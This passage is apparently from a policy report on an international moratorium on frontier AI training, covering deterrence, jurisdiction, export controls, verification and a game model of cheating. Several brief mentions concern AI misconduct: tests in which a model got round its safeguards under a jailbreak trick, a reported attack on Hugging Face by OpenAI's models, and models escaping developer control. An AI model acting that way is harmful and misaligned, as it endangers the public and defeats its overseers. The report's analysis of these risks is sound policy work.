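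The strategy also has a safety argument. If the United States and China are nearly level, companies will cut corners on safety and governments will hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are already less careful. It cites a finding that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and tests by CAISI in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly harmful requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with China but expects them to go best when the United States has a large lead.

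Judging by Gan's model, a large American lead would make an agreement easier to police. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But a large American lead would also make the agreement less attractive to China, which would be accepting second place. Chinese experts quoted by Qi already see both sides of the American debate, slowing down and pressing ahead, as attempts to contain their country.

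Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but doubts that a lead in AI would bring the dominance Amodei expects. Manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too, and if AI became powerful enough to outweigh them, the United States might not be able to control it. Leading also does not require developing AI as fast as possible. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, and considers this a more lasting advantage than a few months' lead in research. The United States could slow its research and still use far more AI than China does. This argument supports a slowdown within one country more than it supports a treaty, and such a slowdown is compatible with Anthropic's strategy.

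### Deterrence without a treaty

Two rivals could also restrain each other by threat. In 2025 the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each power would watch the other's most advanced AI projects. If one seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the rest, its rival would disable the project, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing data centres. Because each would expect this response, neither would try to build such an AI.

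The threat is plausible because the losing side would have so much to lose. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* compares an American superintelligence to a device that could have shot down every Soviet missile. The Soviet Union would have had to act before the device was finished, and China might reason the same way. Deterrence also needs no common training limit, international staff or signed agreement, so it appeals to governments that distrust treaties.

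Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work reliably. Governments have not agreed which training runs would justify it, and such a run would be harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. A government that guessed wrong could start a war over an ordinary commercial model. Sabotage may only delay a project whose code and staff survive, and countries can protect their data centres or spread the work over many sites. Gan cites work by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noting that technological advances could make deterrence temporary. Deterrence would also do little to prevent accidents with models below the threshold for an attack.

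Scher and colleagues' Protective Actions rely on the same methods, but their agreement would specify in advance what each government must not do and provide for inspections before anyone resorted to force. Under deterrence alone, each side must decide for itself what it will not tolerate and guess what the other will not tolerate.

### Testing without a ban

Castro and Amodei both want testing instead of a ban, but Amodei's proposal is stricter. ITIF recommends incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. Amodei wants compulsory tests by qualified third parties for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

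The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the rules that Anthropic published with Amodei's essay. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to hire an independent evaluator, publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. An assignment system would keep developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

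Testing would preserve most of the benefits that Castro and Bostrom want to protect, and Congress could require it without waiting for China. It would not need worldwide inspectors or create a pause that a rival could exploit. But the rules leave a gap for small companies. MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly $10 million. A small company could therefore cross the compute threshold while staying far below both financial thresholds.

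A larger weakness of all limits on release is that government would act only after the developer had trained the model. American testing rules would apply to Chinese developers only if they wanted to sell in the United States, so the Chinese government could train any model for its own use.

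## How far a government's power reaches beyond its territory

A government that banned large training runs at home would soon have to deal with runs abroad, because developers can rent chips in other countries. International law gives governments considerable freedom to make rules about conduct in other countries, but very little to enforce them there.

### Making rules and enforcing them

Jurisdiction to prescribe is a country's right to make rules for particular people or conduct. Jurisdiction to enforce is its right to carry out those rules by physical or legal compulsion. The leading case on both arose in 1926, when a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and killed eight Turkish nationals. Turkey prosecuted a French officer, and France objected. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey in 1927, on its president's casting vote.

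Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, traces today's rules to that judgment. A country may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another State" unless a treaty or custom permits it. The court was more relaxed about making rules and left countries wide discretion. Kamminga thinks it overstated that discretion, because in practice a country needs a sufficient connection to the conduct it regulates. Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, describes the connections that governments rely on, and four of them matter most for AI training:

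- Territory: a country may regulate whatever happens on its soil, whoever does it.
- Nationality: it may regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. The United States extends some sanctions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, despite other countries' protests.
- Effects: it may regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. American courts developed this ground in antitrust cases and the European Union now uses it against American technology companies, but countries disagree about its limits.
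- Security: it may regulate foreign acts that threaten its essential interests, such as espionage or counterfeiting its currency.

International law barely limits what a government may call a security threat. Ryngaert cites the 2020 national security law for Hong Kong, which, read literally, covers foreigners who criticise Chinese policy from abroad. If frontier training could end in a worldwide catastrophe, Kenya or Brazil could argue on the same ground that it may outlaw a training run in Texas. Many more governments could therefore claim the right to forbid a run than could stop one.

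A treaty could go further and make illegal training a crime that any member may prosecute, wherever it happened. The UN Convention against Torture, for example, requires members to prosecute or extradite suspects they find on their territory. But Ryngaert notes that members can't, in principle, invoke such a duty against nationals of countries that haven't ratified the treaty. Engineers from those countries might therefore be safe from prosecution even when they travel to member countries.

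A government needs another country's consent to enforce its laws there. The other country can give this consent in advance by treaty. A government doesn't need that consent to compel people at home to change what they do abroad. For example, an American court can order a company in San Francisco to stop a training run in another country and fine it for every day it refuses. Most of the foreign reach of powerful countries depends on such orders.

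Computer networks make it less clear where enforcement takes place. If an American agency hacked into a foreign data centre and shut down a training run, the host country could reasonably call this enforcement on its soil. Ryngaert observes that the strict territorial rule is already under pressure in cyberspace.

### A training run in the Gulf

Suppose an American company trains a frontier model at a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, like Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced for Abu Dhabi in 2025. Nvidia designed the chips in the United States, and TSMC made them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML. The training run exceeds an agreed limit, and the company refuses to stop.

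| Country | What it could lawfully forbid | What it could physically stop |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | The run, because it takes place there | The run itself, by cutting the power |
| United States | The run, because the company is American; exports of chips to the data centre | The company's staff, money and computers in the United States; further chip deliveries |
| Taiwan | Further chip exports from its factories | Further chip deliveries |
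| Netherlands | Exports and servicing of lithography machines | New machines and spare parts for TSMC |
| Any other country | Possibly the run, on grounds of effects or security; sale of the model at home | The company's staff and assets on its own territory; local sales |

The Emirati government has the most direct power over data centres in the UAE. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats complete shutdown as the last resort for a monitored data centre, and describes it as reliable because the operator can cut power to every chip from a single point. The paper sets aside law and sovereignty, which matter a great deal here because Emirati police can enter and order the operator to cut the power, while American marshals would need the Emirati government's permission. The government might not need to send police, since G42's chairman is also its national security adviser.

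The United States could act through the company. Its headquarters, bank accounts and most of its senior researchers are probably in the United States, and an engineer there could end the run remotely. If the Emirati government ordered the company to continue, the company would face conflicting orders. Ryngaert notes that international law does not formally rank the grounds of jurisdiction. An American company would probably obey Washington because the US government can imprison its executives.

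This power would weaken if the company moved. The United States claims authority over an Emirati subsidiary with an American parent, but other governments dispute such claims. If the founders set up a new Emirati company with no American owners, the United States could still regulate any Americans who worked there, much as it already does in chipmaking. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes 2023 rules that keep Americans from supporting advanced Chinese semiconductor manufacturing. If the company had no American owners or staff, Washington would have to rely mainly on restricting its supply of chips.

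As suppliers, Taiwan and the Netherlands could hinder the company's later models but could do very little about this training run. A Dutch export licence covers a machine in a Taiwanese factory, and the chips used in this run went through that machine long ago.

If an American company were training a model in the United Arab Emirates, the Emirati government could end the run alone, and the American government probably could too, as long as the company stayed American. If neither was willing, no other country could lawfully stop the run in time. Likewise, if a Chinese company were training in Malaysia, the governments of Malaysia and China would matter most.

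### Existing powers to stop a training run

No government appears to have a published law that lets it halt a training run because of what the model might be able to do. The European Union has the most developed rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, although the developer can try to show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before the run ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

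These duties apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the model was trained. The American company in the Gulf would have to meet them once it offered its model to Europeans, and it would need a representative in the EU. The Commission can have a model withdrawn from the European market and can fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts military uses, as well as research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could keep the Gulf model out of Europe but could not stop its training. The Act's threshold is also ten times the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaties.

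Other countries may also resist European rules that reach too far beyond Europe. In 2011 the EU's highest court upheld a scheme that charged foreign airlines for the emissions of flights to and from Europe, including the parts outside European airspace. Foreign governments protested strongly, and the EU limited the scheme to flights within Europe.

American states have laws on frontier AI too. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The largest must publish safety plans, and all must report critical safety incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't let officials stop a training run. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate frontier developers.

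The US federal government has acted without a specific statute. In June 2026, it issued a directive to halt foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). The directive restricted who could use existing models but did not limit what Anthropic could train. Even so, Shivaram (2026, *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation*) reported widespread confusion about the government's legal authority to suspend AI technology. A few days before the directive, Heath (2026, *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*) had argued that President Trump's new executive order on AI relied on broad executive discretion and tried to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

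By October the administration had a framework for frontier models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system. The government had not published it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Such informal pressure might well stop an American company, because the company also needs export licences, contracts and official goodwill. But it would be a poor basis for an international agreement, because China could not check American compliance against a rule it had never seen, and a later official could drop the rule without telling anyone.

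Several bills would give the federal government clearer powers:

- A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it judges capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Its sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.
- The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also introduced in July, would require licensed outside evaluators to assess frontier developers.
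- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would give the government a much narrower power. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

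Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to suspend a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. The court would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. It would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of not suspending the model. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting the development of frontier models, partly because it would stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

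Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part on state laws, but the imminence test would be a bigger obstacle to a moratorium. The government would struggle to show that a half-trained model posed an imminent danger, and a moratorium is meant to stop training before anyone can show this. If Congress passed the draft as leaked and the United States later joined a moratorium, Congress would need to pass another law to carry it out. Of the recent federal bills, the one from Sanders and Casar comes closest to such a law because it would pause development itself.

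China's government faces fewer legal obstacles at home. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public and exclude internal research, but officials have stopped companies without a law written for the purpose. In November 2020 they halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to start. Whether China kept a promise to stop domestic training would therefore depend more on its leaders' intentions than on the wording of a statute.

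### Export controls

The United States has the longest reach abroad because of its position in the chip supply chain. Its foreign direct product rule extends American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in plants whose essential equipment depends on them. Almost every advanced chip factory meets at least one of these conditions. A buyer in Abu Dhabi may therefore need an American licence for a chip that has never been in the United States.

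In 1982 the United States tried to stop foreign companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. It suspended the measure after European governments protested and used blocking statutes, which forbid a country's companies to obey a foreign rule. Today Taiwan and the Netherlands mostly cooperate with US chip controls, partly because they share some of the aims and partly because their companies TSMC and ASML need American tools, parts and customers.

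A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the controls from shipping chips to renting them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence for advanced chips that the exporter knows will go to certain data centres, "wherever located". It covers data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator needs a licence.

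Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for significant computing power at 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or a group of linked ones. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold equals:

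12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s

At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in:

10^24 ÷ (760 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.3 × 10^6 seconds, or about 38 days

A Chinese developer could therefore stay just below the threshold and still reach the limit in the draft treaties in under six weeks. The threshold may be low enough to slow China's largest projects, but a moratorium with a limit of 10^24 FLOP would need a much lower threshold.

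The November rule would not affect the American company in the Gulf, because the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on the size of the training run. But American officials could adapt its design to require a licence for chips in any foreign data centre that hosts a run above an agreed limit. They already require licences to ship advanced chips to the Emirates, and could make those licences conditional on the operator reporting large runs and refusing illegal ones.

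The American government has been more lenient about chips already installed. In guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that bona fide operators did not have to stop using them. The stricter November rule gives data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a business that plans to expand, but it would hardly deter a developer that needed only one more training run.

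The United States also threatens to restrict imports from countries whose governments tolerate evasion of the rule, to require more licences, or to give those countries a lower status in its export control system. It already requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Governments enforcing a moratorium could make the same threats, although a threatened government might object that the country making them was exempting its own companies.

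American export controls cover goods and technology that leave the United States or change hands abroad, but generally not what an American company does with its own chips at home. The US government could therefore probably restrict a large training run in Abu Dhabi by regulation, but would probably need an act of Congress to impose a lasting ban on the same run in Tennessee. Belfield suggests closing this gap by letting companies accumulate large numbers of chips, at home or abroad, only if they accept oversight of their training.

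A supplier can also loosen its controls for commercial or diplomatic reasons. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing applications for licences to sell China certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. If a moratorium depended on American licences, other members would want a say in decisions like this one.

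On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own controls, which would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

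If the company in the Gulf were Chinese, these rules might require it to get Beijing's approval before taking restricted models or methods to Abu Dhabi. That would give China some of the power over its developers' foreign projects that the United States has through chips. But the controls apply to what leaves China, and the proposal does not limit the size of a training run, at home or abroad.

### Legal means against holdouts

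Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds only the countries that join it. If the United Arab Emirates stayed outside a moratorium, it could host a training run above the limit without breaking the agreement. Members would need some other legal basis for stopping the run.

A UN Security Council resolution could require every country to forbid AI training above a set limit. In 2004, the Council's Resolution 1540 similarly required every country to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. A resolution on training would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. If the United States and China had agreed on a moratorium, they might win over the other permanent members, Russia, France and Britain, but any of the five could still veto action against itself.

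A binding resolution may also fail to change a determined government's behaviour. The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006, and North Korea has continued to build nuclear weapons. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

Members could still impose their own sanctions without the Council. A country is generally free to stop trading with another unless a treaty requires the trade. World Trade Organization rules contain a security exception, but a panel held in 2019 that a government invoking it must explain its security interests well enough to show that they are genuine, rather than simply declare that the exception applies. A government that restricted trade to enforce a moratorium would have to do much the same.

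Sanctions on foreign companies for dealing with a holdout are more controversial. Kamminga describes how other governments protested or passed blocking statutes when the United States imposed sanctions of this kind over Cuba and Iran. American courts have treated a dollar payment that passes through a New York bank as enough of a connection to apply US law. Ryngaert considers such slight connections problematic, but applying US law on this basis could make it very hard for an Emirati data centre to pay its foreign suppliers.

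A treaty can put pressure on countries outside it, as the 1987 Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer did. Members had to stop trading with non-members in the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and later in listed products containing them, such as refrigerators. Non-members could avoid these restrictions by showing that they were following the treaty's rules. Every UN member eventually joined. The trade limits seem to have influenced exporters such as South Korea, though affordable substitutes and a fund for poorer countries also helped.

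A moratorium could restrict trade in chips and servers with non-members, as the Montreal Protocol did for ozone-depleting chemicals and the refrigerators containing them. AI services would be harder to control, because customs officers cannot tell what kind of model produced an answer or a piece of software. The Protocol's members had a similar problem with goods made using the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them. In 1993 they decided that banning such imports was not feasible. Members of a moratorium could probably block chip exports to a holdout more effectively than imports of what its models produced.

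Nuclear suppliers restrict trade without a treaty. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992, its members have generally refused major nuclear exports to any country, other than the five recognised nuclear powers, that doesn't accept international inspection of all its nuclear material. Each government carries out the group's guidelines through its own export laws. Countries that supply chips could restrict exports in the same way, without waiting for every country to ratify an agreement.

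A powerful member can weaken such a group by pressing for exceptions. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India at the urging of the United States, although India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chip suppliers might face the same pressure to exempt a favoured country in the Gulf.

Members would face the strictest limits on using force, which the UN Charter prohibits against another country except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack. Many governments also accept self-defence against an attack that is clearly imminent, but training a model is not an armed attack, and its dangers may be years away or never appear. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, saying it had to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, the Council unanimously condemned the strike.

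A government might argue instead that the holdout was breaking a more general duty not to let its territory be used to cause serious harm to another country. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal applied this duty when it held Canada responsible for fumes that damaged farms in the United States. If hosting a dangerous run broke the duty, an injured country could respond by suspending some of its own obligations, such as those under a trade treaty, but it still could not use force. The tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury, which would be very hard to provide for a catastrophe that had not happened.

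The Protective Actions in Scher and colleagues' draft would have a weaker legal basis against non-members than against members. Members could consent to them in advance, though lawyers would dispute how far that consent extends, while non-members would have given none. Article 103 of the UN Charter also puts UN members' duties under the Charter above their duties under any other treaty. Even a cyberattack that did no physical damage could violate a non-member's sovereignty.

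These rules would not physically prevent a strike. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. Many international lawyers considered the attacks illegal, but the United States could have vetoed any condemnation by the UN Security Council. China could do the same if it attacked a data centre. A coalition of middle powers without a permanent member would have no veto, so the ban on force would restrain it more than it would restrain the United States and China, which do most frontier training.

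## Whether violations could be found and answered in time

Even a government with full legal power to stop an illegal training run has to find out about the run in time. US Vice President J. D. Vance has said he doesn't know whether to pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). Supporters of a moratorium answer that rivals don't have to trust each other if each can check what the other is doing.

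### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest thing to check, because inspectors can follow them from the factory to a declared data centre and count them there. MIRI judges in its summary of verification methods that governments could begin inspecting data centres almost immediately with current technology. Inspectors would also look for signs of tampering and install cameras.

It is harder to check what the chips are doing, because most chips that serve customers can also train models. The table compares the main methods.

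| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and site inspections | How many chips a declared site has | Ready, if the host country agrees |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Ready for large sites |
| Electricity records | How much power a site uses | Ready, if the utility cooperates |
| Tamper-detecting meters on chips and cables | How hard chips work and how much they communicate | Needs development |
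| Location checks by the chips themselves | Roughly where each chip is | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Activity logs, with samples re-run on trusted hardware | Whether chips did large-scale training | Needs hardware that both sides trust |
| Monitoring built into new chips | What kind of computation a chip performs | Years away, if feasible |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Ready |

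Experts disagree most about monitoring built into chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, reports estimates of what it would take that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Such monitoring is difficult because a chip's owner may be a government skilled enough to tamper with it.

Each government will also want to keep its models and military work secret from the inspectors. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests putting special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and building one data centre that both sides have verified. Computers there could check sensitive records without revealing them to either government. The *Fingerprinting* paper proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster of chips.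 This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the owner used the cluster, but they would need other methods to decide whether that use was legal.

None of this is ready for use between rivals. David (in Somerville), a blogger who writes as a non-expert, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that a pause today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let members switch the data centres back on. Today's methods could therefore support a moratorium, but with much more disruption, because hospitals and businesses would lose AI services as well as the developers.

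When Cold War negotiators couldn't agree on intrusive checks, they settled for a partial ban on nuclear tests. The treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, which would have required such checks, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested methods for measuring underground explosions, which Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) describe as help for later arms control. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group including Chinese and Western scholars, explore similar joint research on AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, their paper, concludes that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Like the 1963 treaty, an early AI agreement might cover only what is easiest to check, which in this case is the largest data centres.

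### Checking limits on research

Counting chips would do little to enforce a ban on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations behind two leading open models took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. The 2025 draft sets its registration threshold at 16. Inspectors would have to learn about such work mainly from people.

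Scher, the draft's lead author, lists 28 possible methods and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering the best for finding secret projects. Governments could pay for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. The commission has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A whistleblower in an authoritarian country would need more than money, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whole families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at chemical plants.

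Declared AI companies would be easier to watch. Full-time auditors could work inside them, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Software could scan a company's code for banned research and alert a person only when it found something. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and supervision together would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

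The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the risk of relying on insiders to reveal violations. It employed tens of thousands of people in breach of a treaty that took effect in 1975, yet Western governments learned its extent only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. An AI project could be much smaller, especially once AI can do most of its researchers' work, which would leave fewer people to interview or to come forward. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He also warns that governments could misuse these methods for political repression, although he thinks whistleblower schemes carry little of that risk.

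### Three tasks and a breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten organise the whole problem around one principle: wherever someone has enough computing capacity to break the agreement, that capacity must be under control. This gives governments three tasks:

- Prevent uncontrolled acquisition: every new chip has to go from the factory to a monitored site.
- Detect capacity outside control: inspectors have to find existing chips that nobody declared.
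- Prevent escape from control: monitored sites must not do forbidden work.

For each task, they look for an enforcement breaking point, which is the training limit (or the matching data centre size) below which a policy stops working. They expect developers to need less compute for the same capability over time, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit and might eventually lower it past the breaking point.

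They find no clear point at which verification fails at monitored sites, because inspectors there watch every chip whatever the limit is. Control over new chips should last for years, since a country can't easily build an advanced chip factory in secret. The search for undeclared chips fails first. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100-equivalents, but smaller ones look much like ordinary commercial buildings and are far more numerous. An earlier study by Pilz and Heim estimated that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

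The breaking point can be compared with the limits in the draft treaties. At 40% of its rated speed, a cluster of 10,000 H100s running for a year would perform:

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

Satellites alone could be enough to monitor a limit of roughly 10^26 FLOP on a year-long training run. The 2025 draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, about a hundred times lower, so its members would also need sales records, informants and chip tracking to find the smaller runs.

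Sales records already help a good deal in tracing AI chips. Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip may not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI has traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings. Even when it has analysed a site perfectly, it may not know who uses the computers there, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

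The search would be hardest at the start. If members controlled all new chips from then on, inspectors would have to find the undeclared chips only once, and those chips would age without being replaced. This makes early chip tracking more valuable than better satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten's 10,000-chip figure depends on a single study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that a government deliberately conceals.

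### Gan's model of cheating and response

Koopmanschap and Barten stop at the moment of detection. Gan models whether a finding would come early enough to be useful.

The two players are a leading country and a follower six months behind. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. Gan values survival at 1 and full control over advanced AI at 4, with control split equally if both pause or both race. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs a country 0.8 and pausing 0.2. Before the cost of monitoring, each country's payoffs are:

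Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

It advances and the rival does not respond in time: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

Both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

It waits while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5. With monitoring, a country that catches its rival in time can restart its own programme. The threat is believable because racing (1.0) is better than waiting (0.6). Let p be the chance of being caught in time. Cheating doesn't pay if:

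p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

p ≥ 0.7/2.2 ≈ 32%

The chance of a timely finding depends on how much monitoring the countries buy and how long they have. If monitoring exposes a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of exposure within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A 32% chance requires m × w to be at least 0.383. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 × m for each. They will therefore pay for at most:

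m = 1.5/27 ≈ 0.0556

The shortest window in which they can afford to deter cheating is:

w = 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months

Cooperation is possible, then, as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than it gains from the agreement.

The follower's window is the time it would need to overtake the paused leader. Because both countries keep adding chips, that time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 7.1 after a year and a half. It falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on the countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If members also stopped adding computing capacity, the window would stay at 12 months.

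### How far the 18.9 months depends on the assumptions

Gan varies several inputs, and the date moves a great deal.

| Change to the example | Last month at which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Unrestrained progress takes twice as long | 19.1 |
| Restarting takes one month instead of no time | 14.8 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
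| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never |
| The leader would get 60% of the control in an open race | 2.9 |

The payoffs matter as much as the technology. Gan says the values of 1 and 4 are not based on evidence, and the monitoring cost is also illustrative. When he instead uses the risks from the scenario that supplied his other inputs, racing becomes so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than restart. The threat to restart, which deters cheating, is then not credible until month 6.1, after safety research has made a race less deadly. Cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. A government that believed racing was this dangerous might therefore find it harder to deter a rival.

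The model also assumes that being overtaken is a decisive loss. But in Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader only temporarily. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower's cheating would not be decisive, and this limit on how long the agreement could last would disappear.

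Deterrence in the model also falls well short of prevention. A country that cheated despite a 32% chance of being caught would succeed 68% of the time, a risk that a government worried about human extinction would hardly accept. Cutting the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what the countries would willingly pay for.

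The exact date is therefore of little use for planning a treaty, but the direction of the effect is more reliable because it depends only on two rivals being at a standstill and the stock of chips growing.

### How withdrawal clauses and end dates affect membership

Members can also leave openly. Governments are more willing to join a treaty they can leave, but if leaving is easy, other members have less reason to rely on the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the exit terms of past treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, ozone and climate. Those terms mostly cover a member that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose, and none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has.

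Members might be able to leave a moratorium treaty even if it had no exit clause. International law generally doesn't let a country quit such a treaty, but there is an exception when circumstances change fundamentally. Finke thinks a non-member gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members would probably count as such a change.

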